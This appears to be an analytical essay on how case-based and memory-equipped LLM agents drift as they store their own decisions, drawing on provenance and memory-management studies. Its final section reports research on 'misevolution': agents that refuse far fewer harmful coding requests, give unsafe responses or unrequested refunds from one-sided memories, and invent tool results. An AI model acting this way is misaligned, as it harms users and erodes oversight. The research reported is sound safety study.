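The boundary starts at $82,500. Taken in rising order, the three refusals move it to $92,500, $102,500 and $112,500. The seed cases already required the first two refusals, but storing those refusals moved the boundary far enough that the third applicant was refused too. Under the reason model, a decision that earlier cases already required adds nothing to the law if its reason is unchanged. A system that copies its nearest case lacks this protection, because every stored ruling extends the area in which later applicants get the same answer.

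In reverse order, the boundary falls to $70,000 and then to $60,000, which is exactly the last applicant's income. If the system refuses that applicant, the boundary ends at $70,000, and if it approves them, it ends at $50,000. Someone with an income of $90,000 would therefore get a loan after one sequence but not the other, even though the same three people applied in both.

The drift in this example is limited because the boundary can never move past either seed, and the gap between r and a can only shrink. When applicants arrive in rising order of income, the gap shrinks from $85,000 to $25,000 after three decisions. Later applicants can move the boundary less and less, so it gradually settles at a point nobody chose. The mechanism is not biased towards refusal. If incomes are spread evenly across the gap, the boundary is as likely to move up as down. Every ruling went the same way here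 because the applicants arrived in rising order.

The system would still have refused the $100,000 applicant if it had consulted more neighbours. The three closest cases are the refusal at $80,000, the approved seed and the refusal at $60,000, so the system's own rulings outvote the seed by two to one. Experience might not correct the mistake either, because a lender sees whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

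### Experiments with house prices and abalone

Leake and Whitehead then measured what happens to a store as it fills with the system's own answers. They used two public datasets, the median prices of 506 types of house around Boston and the ages of 4,177 abalone, a kind of shellfish. Each system started with 100 cases and their correct answers. For a new problem, it took the nearest case and scaled the price by the difference in house size, or the age by the difference in length. It stored the result and deleted a random case, so the store stayed at 100.

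In the first test, the system received the correct answer to each problem after a delay of 1 to 50 further problems. It then corrected that case and every case related to it. The average error of the stored cases rose until the first correction arrived, then slowly fell. The error rose higher when the delay was longer. The relevant delay is the number of decisions made before the correction, so a refund agent that handles a thousand requests before a supervisor's weekly review has a delay of up to a thousand.

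Some of this rise would have occurred even if errors never built on one another, because estimates gradually replaced the 100 exact answers that the store began with. The second test was a more direct measure of whether errors accumulated. The system solved 1,000 new problems without feedback. After each one, the researchers compared the average error of the store with the average number of adaptations separating its cases from a verified answer, and found that the two rose together.

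That result fits the idea that errors compound, but the graph needs caution because it shows averages of only about 0.1 to 0.35 adaptations per case. After 1,000 random replacements in a store of 100, almost none of the original cases should survive, so the average should be at least one. Leake and Whitehead may have rescaled the axis, so the direction of the relationship is more informative than its slope. They also note that the slope depends on the adaptation method. Theirs was deliberately simple, and a more accurate one would add less error at each step.

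These experiments tested numerical predictions, not judgements about rules. The researchers could calculate exactly how wrong each stored answer was because a house has a price and an abalone has an age, whereas a request for a late refund may have no single correct answer. They also used mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of errors and so can't be used to distinguish drift in a consistent direction from drift without one.

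### Tracing where a case came from

Leake and Whitehead's remedy is to record the *provenance* of every case, meaning where it came from. The record lists the source of a case from outside, or the earlier case that the system adapted to produce its own. These links form a family tree. If a reviewer later finds that the shop's day-33 refund was a mistake, they can trace the links to the day-36 refund that relied on it, and then to any later refunds based on that one.

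To test this, they gave the system the correct answer for one randomly chosen stored case after each of 200 problems, and compared several ways of passing the correction on. They repeated the test 100 times.

- With no passing on, the system corrected only the chosen case. This gave the highest error on both datasets.
- Passing the correction down, to the case's children or to all its descendants, worked best. The best methods cut the error by 12% to 17%.
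- Passing it up, to the parent or to all ancestors, helped less. A case has only one parent but can have many children, so fewer cases benefited.
- Passing it to all similar cases, whatever their origin, did nearly as well as passing it to children on the abalone data. On the housing data it was only about as good as passing it up.

Following the family links took less than two seconds of computing per 1,000 problems on an ordinary computer of the time. Looking for similar cases took much longer because the program had to search the whole store.

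Using provenance to decide which cases to check brought a larger benefit. In the last test, the system again received one correct answer per problem, over 100 problems and 25 trials. When that answer was for the case with the most adaptations behind it, the error was 75% lower on the abalone data and 82% lower on the housing data than when it was for a random case. The same rule would select the lender's third refusal, because that decision derives from the refused seed through two intermediate rulings. The approved seed, which supports approval, is much closer to the applicant.

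These gains required mainly the expert's time. The simulated expert supplied one perfect answer for every problem the system solved, whereas the help desk heard back from fewer than one user in twelve. The improvement would probably be smaller if corrections were sparser or less reliable, but knowing which case to check would matter even more.

Corrections to verdicts are also harder to pass on than corrections to prices. If a house was worth 10% more than the system estimated, the system can reasonably scale up the estimates derived from it. But suppose a loan officer decides that the $80,000 applicant should have had the loan. The refusal at $100,000 now looks wrong too, since it was based on the $80,000 refusal and the applicant earns more. The correction doesn't show that the refusal at $60,000 was wrong, yet a program that passed corrections up the tree would reverse it, and then the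 seed at $40,000 as well. For verdicts, provenance is better used to list cases to reconsider than to correct them automatically.

A system that records which case each estimate came from can also flag a case that is correct but makes a poor precedent. Leake and Whitehead imagine a house that sold for an unusually high price because the buyers wanted to live near their babysitter. The recorded price is accurate, but estimates based on it will usually be too high. If the system checked only its new estimates, it would correct each of them but continue to base later ones on the same case. By tracing the errors back to their source, it can detect the pattern and attach a warning to the case.

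Tracing a decision back to earlier cases is harder when the system is an agent built on a language model. In the 2007 experiments, each new case was derived from exactly one earlier case. An agent may read five old rulings along with a policy, and a log can show which rulings it read but not which of them affected the answer. A shop could at least keep the agent's own rulings separate from those a person has confirmed. HOMER, an earlier help-desk system, similarly distinguished between cases taken straight from operators and cases an author had verified.

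### Who decides the cases in an alignment repository

Some researchers want to use repositories of decided cases to align language models, that is, to make them behave as people intend. A written principle such as "be fair" leaves much of the interpretation to the model, while examples can show what people take fairness to require. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) includes such repositories in its survey of ways to apply legal reasoning to AI. Whether a repository can drift depends on who makes the rulings in it.

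Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal in *Case Repositories*. They collected 33 legal questions that someone might ask an AI system, many from an online forum for legal advice. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts would change the appropriate response, such as whether a mobile game has users who are minors. GPT-4 then wrote variations on each question by changing such facts. Members of the public were to edit the variations and rate five kinds of response to each, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts.

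A model wrote many of the cases in this scheme, but people supplied the judgements, so a bad answer from GPT-4 would not become a precedent unless people approved it. Models still have some influence, because the model that wrote cases helps determine which situations people are asked about, and the researchers derived the five kinds of response from the habits of existing models.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested how well human rulings guide new decisions. Their system retrieved 15 past cases with similar wording, asked a language model which were applicable precedents, and derived the decision from those. They compared it with a model given written guidelines instead. The tasks were to moderate comments for three Reddit communities and to rate how toxic posts would seem to two groups of people. Decisions based on precedents were significantly more accurate for four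 of the five groups, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points.

Chen and Zhang also ran a version in which people made the decisions. For the same four groups, precedents improved on guidelines only when they were binding, meaning that a participant's answer had to follow from the cases they had marked as applicable. Participants who read the cases and then decided freely did not do significantly better than those with guidelines. This strongly supports binding precedent when the precedents are right. But binding would also make a wrong precedent more harmful, because the decision-maker could not depart from it.

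The method treats past judgements as a reliable source of truth. That was reasonable in these tests because the precedents were human decisions and the system did not add its own. The gains in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform if the repository grew by storing the model's own answers, which would then serve as precedents for later ones.

A repository can also set the verdict in advance and let the model write the reasons. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 500 harmful requests. Each model wrote its own reasoning, guided by a short safety rule and some example cases, and then complied or refused. The training penalised compliance and rewarded refusals that came with reasoning. For one of the models, a common method of tricking it into compliance succeeded 20.4% of the time after training,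 down from 44.4%. The model did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Every request in the training set was harmful, so the correct verdict did not depend on the model's own judgment, and the model could not teach itself to comply. Training supervised the model's reasoning much less. In the main experiments, any reasoning earned the full reward as long as the model refused, because the researchers had found that the reasoning was generally sound when the verdict was correct. The model could still refuse for a reason that was too broad.

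Designers have a practical reason to let the model make the rulings too. Feng and colleagues expect that new questions will often have no close precedent, and want experts and the public to help decide them. That takes time, and a busy system may receive more new questions in a day than a workshop can discuss in a month. Leaving the repository unchanged would avoid drift, but its rulings can stop representing the community because, as Chen and Zhang point out, a community's norms change as its membership does.

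### Predicting how a model will extend its cases

Even when people make every ruling, the model has to decide which past cases resemble the new one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, and that it is hard to know which similarities and differences matter. If experts identify a user's age as relevant, a repository can include the same case with users of different ages, but a model may still rely on a feature that nobody thought to vary. The essay concludes that nobody can fully predict how a model will extend its cases to a new one. Adding examples until every relevant feature is clear would mean covering almost every possible situation.

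The essay proposes combining the cases with *meta-rules* that specify which kinds of similarity and difference should count. Judges' written opinions could serve as a guide, since they explain why one case is like or unlike another. The public should also have a say in the meta-rules and be able to reject a bad extension, as a legislature can overturn a court's decision.

The refund agent might have a meta-rule that a delay counts only when the customer could not have prevented it. But meta-rules need interpretation too. The essay itself quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but never remove it, because they also consist of general terms. Someone would still have to decide whether a customer could have prevented a delay caused by a cancelled flight.

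### What recent agents retain

Several agents from 2025 and 2026 combine a language model with case-based reasoning, but they differ in what they keep. *Memento* (2025) describes an agent for research tasks that stores every new case as a record of the situation, what the agent did, and a reward (a score for how well it went). The agent improves by collecting cases and learning which ones to retrieve, while the language model stays unchanged.

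The reward replaces the "revise" step. When it is based on a known answer, the agent can store its failures and recognise them as failures. A refund agent seldom has a known answer to check against, and if it graded its own decisions, the reward would add little information beyond the decisions themselves.

*Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) notes that Memento keeps all incoming cases without filtering them for quality. It raises the concern of *swamping*, in which a store grows so large that the effort of searching it outweighs the benefit of the cases. Drift is a separate problem that can occur even in a small store. The lender had only four cases on file when it refused the applicant with $100,000.

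A different approach is to store lessons instead of answers. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) has the agent extract reusable knowledge from completed cases instead of simply imitating old solutions. This may prevent some blind copying, because the agent no longer has a past answer to repeat. It also makes mistakes harder to trace, because a lesson may draw on dozens of cases, and correcting one of them does not show how the lesson should change. A bad lesson about refunds can also affect more requests than a single bad refund on file, which mostly affects requests that resemble it.

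## How an agent's stored decisions affect its later accuracy

The house-price experiments measured what happens to a case base as it fills with the system's own answers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran similar tests on agents built on language models. They mostly chose tasks with known answers, so they could count how often the agent was right as its memory grew.

### From a new task to a stored record

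An agent with a memory usually takes five steps with each task:

1. A text encoder, which is a separate model, turns the new task into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts with a similar meaning.
2. A search compares this embedding with those of the tasks in memory and picks the K closest records.
3. The program copies those records into the text that the language model reads, where they serve as worked examples.
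4. The model carries out the task.
5. The program decides whether to add the task and the model's work to the memory. It may also delete older records.

A common measure of closeness in step 2 is the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The search compares only tasks, so it finds a wrong answer to a similar task as easily as a right one. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can learn only from what it stores in step 5 and retrieves in step 2.

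A record can hold a *trajectory*, which lists what the agent did and observed, or a *lesson*, which a model infers from one or more trajectories. For example, a model might infer the lesson "Look for mugs in drawers" from a trajectory in which the agent opened two drawers and found the mug in the second. A trajectory can be accurate even if the decision it records was bad, while a lesson can be false because it is a claim about other tasks.

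### Storing everything, or only what was right

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied trajectories. They ran three agents through long sequences of tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

- EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches hospital records. It had 2,392 questions and retrieved four past examples for each.
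- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It had 2,000 driving scenes and retrieved one example for each. A plan succeeded if it stayed close enough, on average, to the recorded path.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack from data about network traffic. It had 1,200 cases and retrieved three examples for each.

Each agent started with 100 to 180 records, and the researchers compared four policies for adding more. The *fixed* policy added nothing, and *add all* stored every attempt. Under *coarse* selection, the agent stored only the attempts that a language model judged successful. *Strict* selection stood in for a human reviewer by comparing each attempt with the known answer.

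Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version at ACL, a major language technology conference, with new runs and a fourth agent. *最先端NLP勉強会2026* (Ida, 2026), a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, reproduces the revised results. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks in both versions.

| Policy | Health records, 2025 | Health records, 2026 | Driving, 2025 | Driving, 2026 | Network attacks, 2025 | Network attacks, 2026 |
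|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.89 | 16.75 | 40.53 | 40.11 | 60.25 | 71.50 |
| Add all | 13.04 | 13.05 | 32.48 | 32.32 | 60.00 | 59.90 |
| Coarse (GPT-4o-mini as judge) | 31.35 | 26.19 | 37.03 | 36.92 | 60.67 | 74.00 |
| Strict | 38.86 | 38.50 | 50.94 | 51.00 | 63.33 | 85.40 |

The figures for the first two agents barely changed between the 2025 version and the revised one, except for coarse selection on health records. The results for network attacks changed much more. Storing everything made almost no difference to that agent's accuracy in the 2025 version, but lowered it by more than 11 percentage points in the revised version. Strict selection had the highest accuracy in every column.

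The agent added in 2026, RegAgent, shows the effect of record quality most clearly. It has to predict the output of a hidden linear function, so the researchers can calculate the exact error of every stored answer. A prediction counts as a success if it is within 1 of the truth. The agent succeeded 67.53% of the time with a fixed memory and 55.48% of the time when it stored every answer. The researchers then let it store only answers within 1.6 of the truth, and tightened the limit to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. Its success rate rose at each step, from 63.18% to 65.78%, 67.35% and 70.95%, but only the tightest limit did better than the fixed memory.

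The quality of the judge had a similar but less consistent effect on the other agents. Ida reports that the driving agent did no better with untrained GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-4.1-mini as judge than with a fixed memory. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 300 attempts labelled as right or wrong raised the driving agent's success rate to 47.37%, compared with 40.11% with the fixed memory. On network attacks, untrained GPT-4.1-mini was a worse judge than GPT-4o-mini (68.80% compared with 74.00%).

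A memory can be useful even when most of its records are wrong. In the 2025 health-records test, coarse selection added 1,781 records, but the agent answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly. Even if every correct attempt was added, more than half of the added records were wrong. The agent still did nearly twice as well as with its fixed memory. The coarse judge was the model's own signal that it had finished, which would at least have kept out many attempts that broke down halfway. Code that retrieves the wrong figure may also help the agent choose which tables to search in a later attempt.

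Comparisons with the fixed memory also mix the effects of size and content, because the growing memories contain more records as well as different ones. With only 100 examples in the fixed memory, the search often returns a poor match. In another test, Xiong and colleagues limited the health-records agent to 100 records and let it replace the least useful ones as it worked. It still did better than with the fixed memory, so the gain did not depend on a large memory.

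### Evidence that the agent follows its records

*Experience-following* is an agent's tendency to produce outputs like those in retrieved memories when the new task resembles the old one. Xiong and colleagues measured it by comparing input similarity (how close the new task was to the retrieved task) with output similarity (how close the agent's new output was to the stored one). For the code-writing agent, they compared the code using a plagiarism detector. As the running average of input similarity rose, the running average of output similarity rose too. They found the same pattern in driving tasks with two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

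This correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions usually have similar answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would also produce similar outputs. The running averages weaken the evidence further, because any two quantities that both rise as the memory fills will look closely related.

A comparison in which only the stored answers differ gives better evidence. For each policy in the driving test, Xiong and colleagues ran a second version that retrieved the same past scenes but showed the agent the recorded path instead of its own earlier plan. Any difference in success therefore came from the agent's own outputs. The versions with correct examples did better from the start. Under add-all and coarse selection, the gap widened as the run continued, as one would expect if the agent copied errors, stored the copies and then copied those. The researchers call this *error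 propagation*.

With strict selection, the agent came to do as well with its own stored plans as with the recorded paths, and by about the 2,000th task it was doing slightly better with its own. Ida suggests that a human driver's path is one acceptable answer and may not be the best example for the agent. RegAgent's tasks have exact answers, and it never did better with its own records than with the correct ones.

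In another test, the researchers added random errors to the initial driving records and stored nothing new. Performance fell quickly within 500 tasks. A bad record can therefore harm many later decisions even when none of those decisions is stored, so auditors who find many errors resembling an old one can't assume that the errors spread from one decision to the next.

Ida also notes that outputs followed the retrieved records more closely when a language model was the judge than under strict selection. The slides describe a possible loop in which the judge passes the kind of work it favors, the agent imitates that work, and the judge passes it again. The experiments did not test this, but such a loop would let a judge's preferences shape an agent's practice even if neither model made an obvious mistake. For example, a refund judge with a slight preference for sympathetic explanations could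 gradually fill the shop's memory with them.

### Using later results to remove records

A stored record can pass a strict check and still be a poor guide to a later task. Xiong and colleagues call this *misaligned experience replay*. The agent retrieves a task that looks similar to the new one but needs a different answer. Similarly, the recorded sale price of one house can be accurate but misleading for valuing others.

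They propose judging a record by what happens after the agent uses it. Under *history-based deletion*, the program waits until the agent has retrieved a record several times and then deletes it if the average result of those later tasks is too low. In symbols, with u₁ to uₙ for the results of the n tasks that used the record and β for the minimum acceptable average, the program deletes it if

(u₁ + ... + uₙ) / n ≤ β

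Deleting stored records based on later task results needs no extra labels if the system already checks how each task turns out. In the 2025 tests, combining this deletion with strict selection raised success on health-record tasks from 38.89% to 42.65% and on network-attack tasks from 63.33% to 67.67%. Driving improved by less than one point. A combined policy that also deleted rarely used records reached 42.88% on the health-record tasks while keeping 248 stored records instead of 1,012.

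With a coarse judge, history-based deletion lowered success from 60.67% to 53.08% on network attacks and from 37.04% to 34.02% in driving. An unreliable judge could now remove good records as well as admit bad ones. Later results therefore lose their advantage as labels when the judge misreads them too.

### How a bad lesson can come back

Lessons add another route for errors. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, published in October 2026, describe a cycle in which a lesson shapes the agent's actions, and a model then infers the same lesson from the record of those actions. They call this *error reproduction*:

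lesson → trajectory → records used for a summary → new lesson

Suppose a household agent has to heat an egg, and its memory contains the lesson "search the cabinets before you use the microwave". The agent wastes several moves searching the cabinets but still heats the egg. Someone later deletes the bad lesson. When a model next looks for patterns in successful attempts, each one includes a cabinet search, so the model writes the lesson again.

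An agent can keep a wrong lesson that wastes effort or adds an unnecessary condition while still getting good results. A lesson that always caused failure would probably be easier to catch, because a comparison with successful attempts would expose it.

Wang and colleagues express the risk as a product of three probabilities. They flag a lesson as suspect if the agent does worse on tasks for which it retrieved that lesson. Let q be the chance that a new summary draws on trajectories the agent produced with a flagged lesson in view. Let α be the chance that the resulting lesson is then flagged too, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance that one round of summarising stores such a lesson is

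q × α × η

If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance would be 18%. The formula describes a single round and doesn't imply that bad lessons multiply. Deleting the original lesson may not be enough, because this stops the agent from retrieving it but leaves the old trajectories in place, so q can stay the same. Any lessons that a model has already derived from those trajectories also remain. To remove the influence, someone would have to find those derived lessons too, or keep the affected trajectories out of future summaries.

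### A memory without stored lessons

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps trajectories and their outcomes but never stores lessons. For each new task, the agent can use old trajectories directly or ask a model to write temporary guidance from them. This guidance can be patterns of action or a broader plan, both drawn from successful attempts, or warnings based on failures. The agent discards the guidance after the task.

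A selector chooses among these four options by looking at up to ten similar past tasks. For each option, it calculates

score = r + c√(log N / n)

where r is the option's average past reward, N is the number of similar tasks and n is how many of them used that option. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the option needed an extra call to the model. Recent and closely similar tasks count for more in the average. The second term, with c set at 0.5, gives rarely used options another chance.

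The tests used three text-based simulated environments: ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks; WebShop, where it looks for a product that fits a description; and ScienceWorld, where it does elementary science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on a separate set of 134 household tasks, 100 shopping tasks or 60 science tasks. They ran everything three times with each of three open-weight models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it.

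The table gives the average task success rate after the tenth round. The "no memory" agent uses ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion is an older method in which an agent writes comments on its own attempts and uses them later.

| Model and environment | No memory | Reflexion | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
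| Llama, household | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, science | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, household | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen, science | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma, household | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
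| Gemma, shopping | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma, science | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates these results. Stored trajectories and stored lessons each beat no memory in all nine settings, and keeping both beat no memory in eight. The title better describes the effect of adding lessons to a memory of trajectories, which lowered success in seven settings by an average of about 6.5 points. With Gemma, adding lessons helped in two of the three environments.

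Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven settings, but Reflexion beat it on Gemma's household tasks, and keeping both kinds of record beat it on Gemma's science tasks. Reflexion's results weaken a general case against stored lessons, because the comments it keeps are a kind of lesson and it did better than the plain lesson memory in seven settings. ExpeL, which extracts rules that apply across tasks, was far less reliable. It raised Qwen's household success to 88.0%, but Llama's success was only 7.2% with it, compared with 29.3% without any memory.

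The round-by-round results give some evidence that errors accumulated. Final scores alone can't show this, because a memory of lessons might have been less useful from the first round. Llama's performance with both kinds of record declined in the later rounds, particularly in science, where it ended below the agent without a memory. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent was stopping too early, because its attempts became shorter, but they did not establish the cause. Performance in other combinations fluctuated or improved.

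The advantage of Anti-Persistence also depends on its settings. With Qwen, the researchers varied how quickly the selector discounts old results, how many trajectories the agent retrieves and how many past tasks the selector consults. On shopping tasks, the default settings gave a success rate of 54.0%, compared with 50.7% for plain stored trajectories, but every alternative value tested gave between 44.7% and 50.0%. On household tasks, Anti-Persistence outperformed plain trajectories with every alternative.

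### Testing whether lessons cause the harm

The most direct test of storing lessons compared two versions of the new design. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but one discarded it afterwards and the other stored it for later retrieval. The version that discarded its guidance did better in all four settings. With Llama, its success rate was 54.7% on household tasks, compared with 26.7% for the other version, and 46.3% on shopping, compared with 34.0%. With Qwen, its lead was smaller, at 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping.

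This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm in these systems, but repeated errors are only one possible reason. Sound guidance written for one task may distract the agent in another. The difference between the two models suggests that some models are much less affected by poor guidance than others, though two are too few to establish a trend.

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of stored lessons to test whether flawed lessons lead to more flawed lessons. They flagged a lesson if the agent retrieved it in at least three test tasks and the agent's success rate on those tasks was at least five percentage points lower than on tasks where it did not retrieve the lesson. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were flagged more often than lessons with no flagged ancestor. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on household tasks.

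The result fits the proposed cycle but doesn't show that the cycle caused it. A lesson about a difficult type of task and a lesson derived from it will tend to be retrieved for the same difficult tasks, so both may be flagged even if they are correct. The criterion is also easy to meet by chance. After three retrievals, the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a gap of five points is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the association, and they don't report the group sizes needed to judge how stable it is.

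In one of two controlled tests of lesson content, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct and an incorrect version of each skill, or set of instructions, for 30 tasks that involved operating apps. Qwen succeeded on 23.0% of the tasks without skills, 40.0% with the correct ones and 20.0% with the incorrect ones. Correct skills therefore added about five successes out of 30 tasks, while incorrect ones removed about one. The incorrect skills did little immediate harm in this test, but it was too short to show whether they would have led to more incorrect skills.

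In the other test, GPT-5.5 checked every new lesson before Qwen's shopping agent could store it. This raised the agent's success rate with the lesson memory from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, the success rate with Anti-Persistence fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The approved lessons may have included errors that GPT-5.5 missed, or they may have been correct but too general and displaced guidance that suited the task better.

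### Filtering records or discarding lessons

Filtering reduces η, the chance that a bad lesson enters the memory. It can be applied to trajectories as well as lessons, and the tests with strict selection show how large the benefit can be. But filtering depends on a reliable judge, and in most of these experiments strict selection relied on the correct answer, which an agent at work usually lacks. An organisation with a perfect check for every decision could correct each one before acting on it, and would need a memory much less.

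A partial check can still be worthwhile, since 300 labelled examples were enough to make a useful judge for the driving agent. For discretionary decisions, however, the labels would reflect the views of certain people at a certain time, so a judge trained on last year's refunds would apply that year's standard for what is exceptional.

Filtering on past success can also favor useless lessons if the system credits every lesson that was in view during a successful attempt, because these lessons can gain credit from easy tasks. AutoRefine, another method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, scores lessons this way and regularly deletes the lowest scorers. It did better than the plain lesson memory in only one of the six settings with Llama and Qwen. AutoRefine also retrieved and wrote lessons differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

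Discarding guidance sets η to zero, because no lesson enters the memory. It also prevents a careless summary of one case from becoming a standing instruction for others. But the trajectories remain in the store, so if the household agent has searched the cabinets in every successful attempt, a model can infer the same bad lesson from them each time. By following that lesson, the agent adds another example to the store. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not prevent this.

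An agent that discards its earlier decisions also loses the reliable lessons in them. Jonathan H. Chen and co-workers at Stanford gave a medical-records agent a memory that let it learn from earlier failures. With GPT-4.1, the agent's success rate on a set of clinical tasks was 91.0% without the memory and 98.0% with it. Such a memory works best when the agent can find out that it failed.

*Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents (2026)* found that memory helped agents that improve one solution step by step, because they repeated fewer mistakes. It was less helpful to agents that explore many alternatives, because it narrowed their search and could lead them to settle too early. Even an accurate record can therefore hold such an agent back.

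Reported gains from memory may also depend on the order of the tasks. *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* repeated such evaluations several times with the tasks in random order, and the gains shrank. Much of the original improvement depended on a default order that happened to work like a curriculum. Because an agent's accuracy is path-dependent in this way, a single run can make a memory look better or worse than it usually is.

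### Accuracy and the scope of a rule

Together, the experiments give strong evidence that agents imitate retrieved work and that unfiltered mistakes can lower later accuracy. The driving test, in which only the stored answers differed, is the best evidence that errors cause further errors. The evidence that agents reproduce errors through lessons is weaker, because it is mainly an association that task difficulty could explain. Neither kind of accumulation is inevitable, since agents improved on their own work when selection was strict.

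These findings don't show that an agent's mandate tends to widen, because accuracy, like the average error in the house-price experiments, doesn't measure the direction of mistakes. If the refund agent wrongly refuses ten customers in January and wrongly pays ten others in June, its accuracy hasn't changed, but it has become more lenient. An agent might also become less accurate because it makes more random mistakes, with no change in how far it stretches the rule.

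Earlier decisions also can't change what counts as success in these tasks. Whether an egg is hot or a database query returns the right figure doesn't depend on how earlier attempts were judged. But earlier rulings can change what a phrase such as "exceptional circumstances" covers, and a strict judge may have no answer outside the record to check against.

Wang and colleagues' procedure could be adapted to this question, because they froze each agent's memory after every round and tested it on the same tasks. They reported the success rate, but studying a rule with a disputed boundary would also require knowing which decisions changed and in which direction. Tests of whether agents refuse less often as their memory grows are more relevant, since a refusal marks a limit on what the agent will do.

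## How an agent's stored decisions affect its standards of conduct

An agent's memory can affect both how well it carries out requests and which requests it agrees to carry out. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it *misevolution* when an agent's own learning leads to unintended harm. They found it in several kinds of learning, including training on a model's own output. In three experiments on memory, they gave agents lessons from ordinary coding work, case histories the researchers had written, and a growing record of the agent's own customer-service decisions.

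### Fewer refusals after ordinary coding work

The coding agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It went through three rounds of learning on 50 real software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. It solved 60% of these problems with this memory and 46% without it.

Shao and colleagues then gave the agent 160 requests for harmful software. It refused 159 (99.4%) without the memory and 87 (54.4%) with it. Successful attacks rose from one to 33. In the other 40 cases with the memory, the agent didn't refuse, but its answer didn't count as a successful attack.

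The agent's memory held lessons about repairing software but no decision about whether to help with a harmful request, so the agent had no precedent to follow. Its large change in conduct is better described as spillover from unrelated work. A reviewer who searched the memory for bad decisions might therefore find none.

The comparison changed the agent's instructions as well as its memory. The original prompt was one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. The new prompt added the stored lessons and encouraged the agent to use them to complete the current task. That encouragement, or the long run of successful work before the request, may have made refusal less likely. A test with the same wording but unrelated text in place of the lessons would help separate these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

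A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed a similar decline. It refused 46.3% of the same requests without a memory and 11.9% after it had stored its work on short programming exercises, a drop of 34.4 percentage points. In a separate comparison, it refused only 36.3% without a memory, so differences in set-up can move the rate by ten points, less than a third of that drop.

The researchers also tested whether memory makes agents more likely to invent results. They gave two models 30 tasks that needed a tool, and disabled the tool. With about 1,300 stored plans from other tasks, Qwen3-Coder made up a result in 22 cases, up from 19, and GPT-4.1 in 21, up from 18. A difference of three cases per model is too small to rely on.

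### Invented records of success and failure

For the second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a new request and a memory of six past interactions, three marked as successes and three as failures. The memory also listed how often each type of action had succeeded. None of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response without a memory, but the average unsafe rate with one was 71.8%.

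The models differed widely in how often they gave unsafe responses. In one run, the judging model counted 14 unsafe responses out of 40 from GPT-5, 23 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges reached almost the same totals. Across the seven models, 63 of 70 responses in customer service were unsafe, compared with 22 of 70 in finance. The researchers suggest that serious stakes trigger a model's safety training more strongly. This explanation fits the finance results better than the medical ones, where 50 of 70 responses were unsafe.

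In one of the customer-service cases, a customer asked about the exchange policy. The agent's memory showed that refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. One past customer had asked about returns, received a refund without requesting it, and given a score of 99. Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the new customer's latest order and cited that interaction as a reason.

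The agent was using a past case, but the prompt also defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90. Given that target and those statistics, a refund was the obvious choice even for an agent with no tendency to follow precedent. The experiment does show that most models readily act on a one-sided record, but it can't show that an agent would build up such a record by itself, because the researchers invented the histories.

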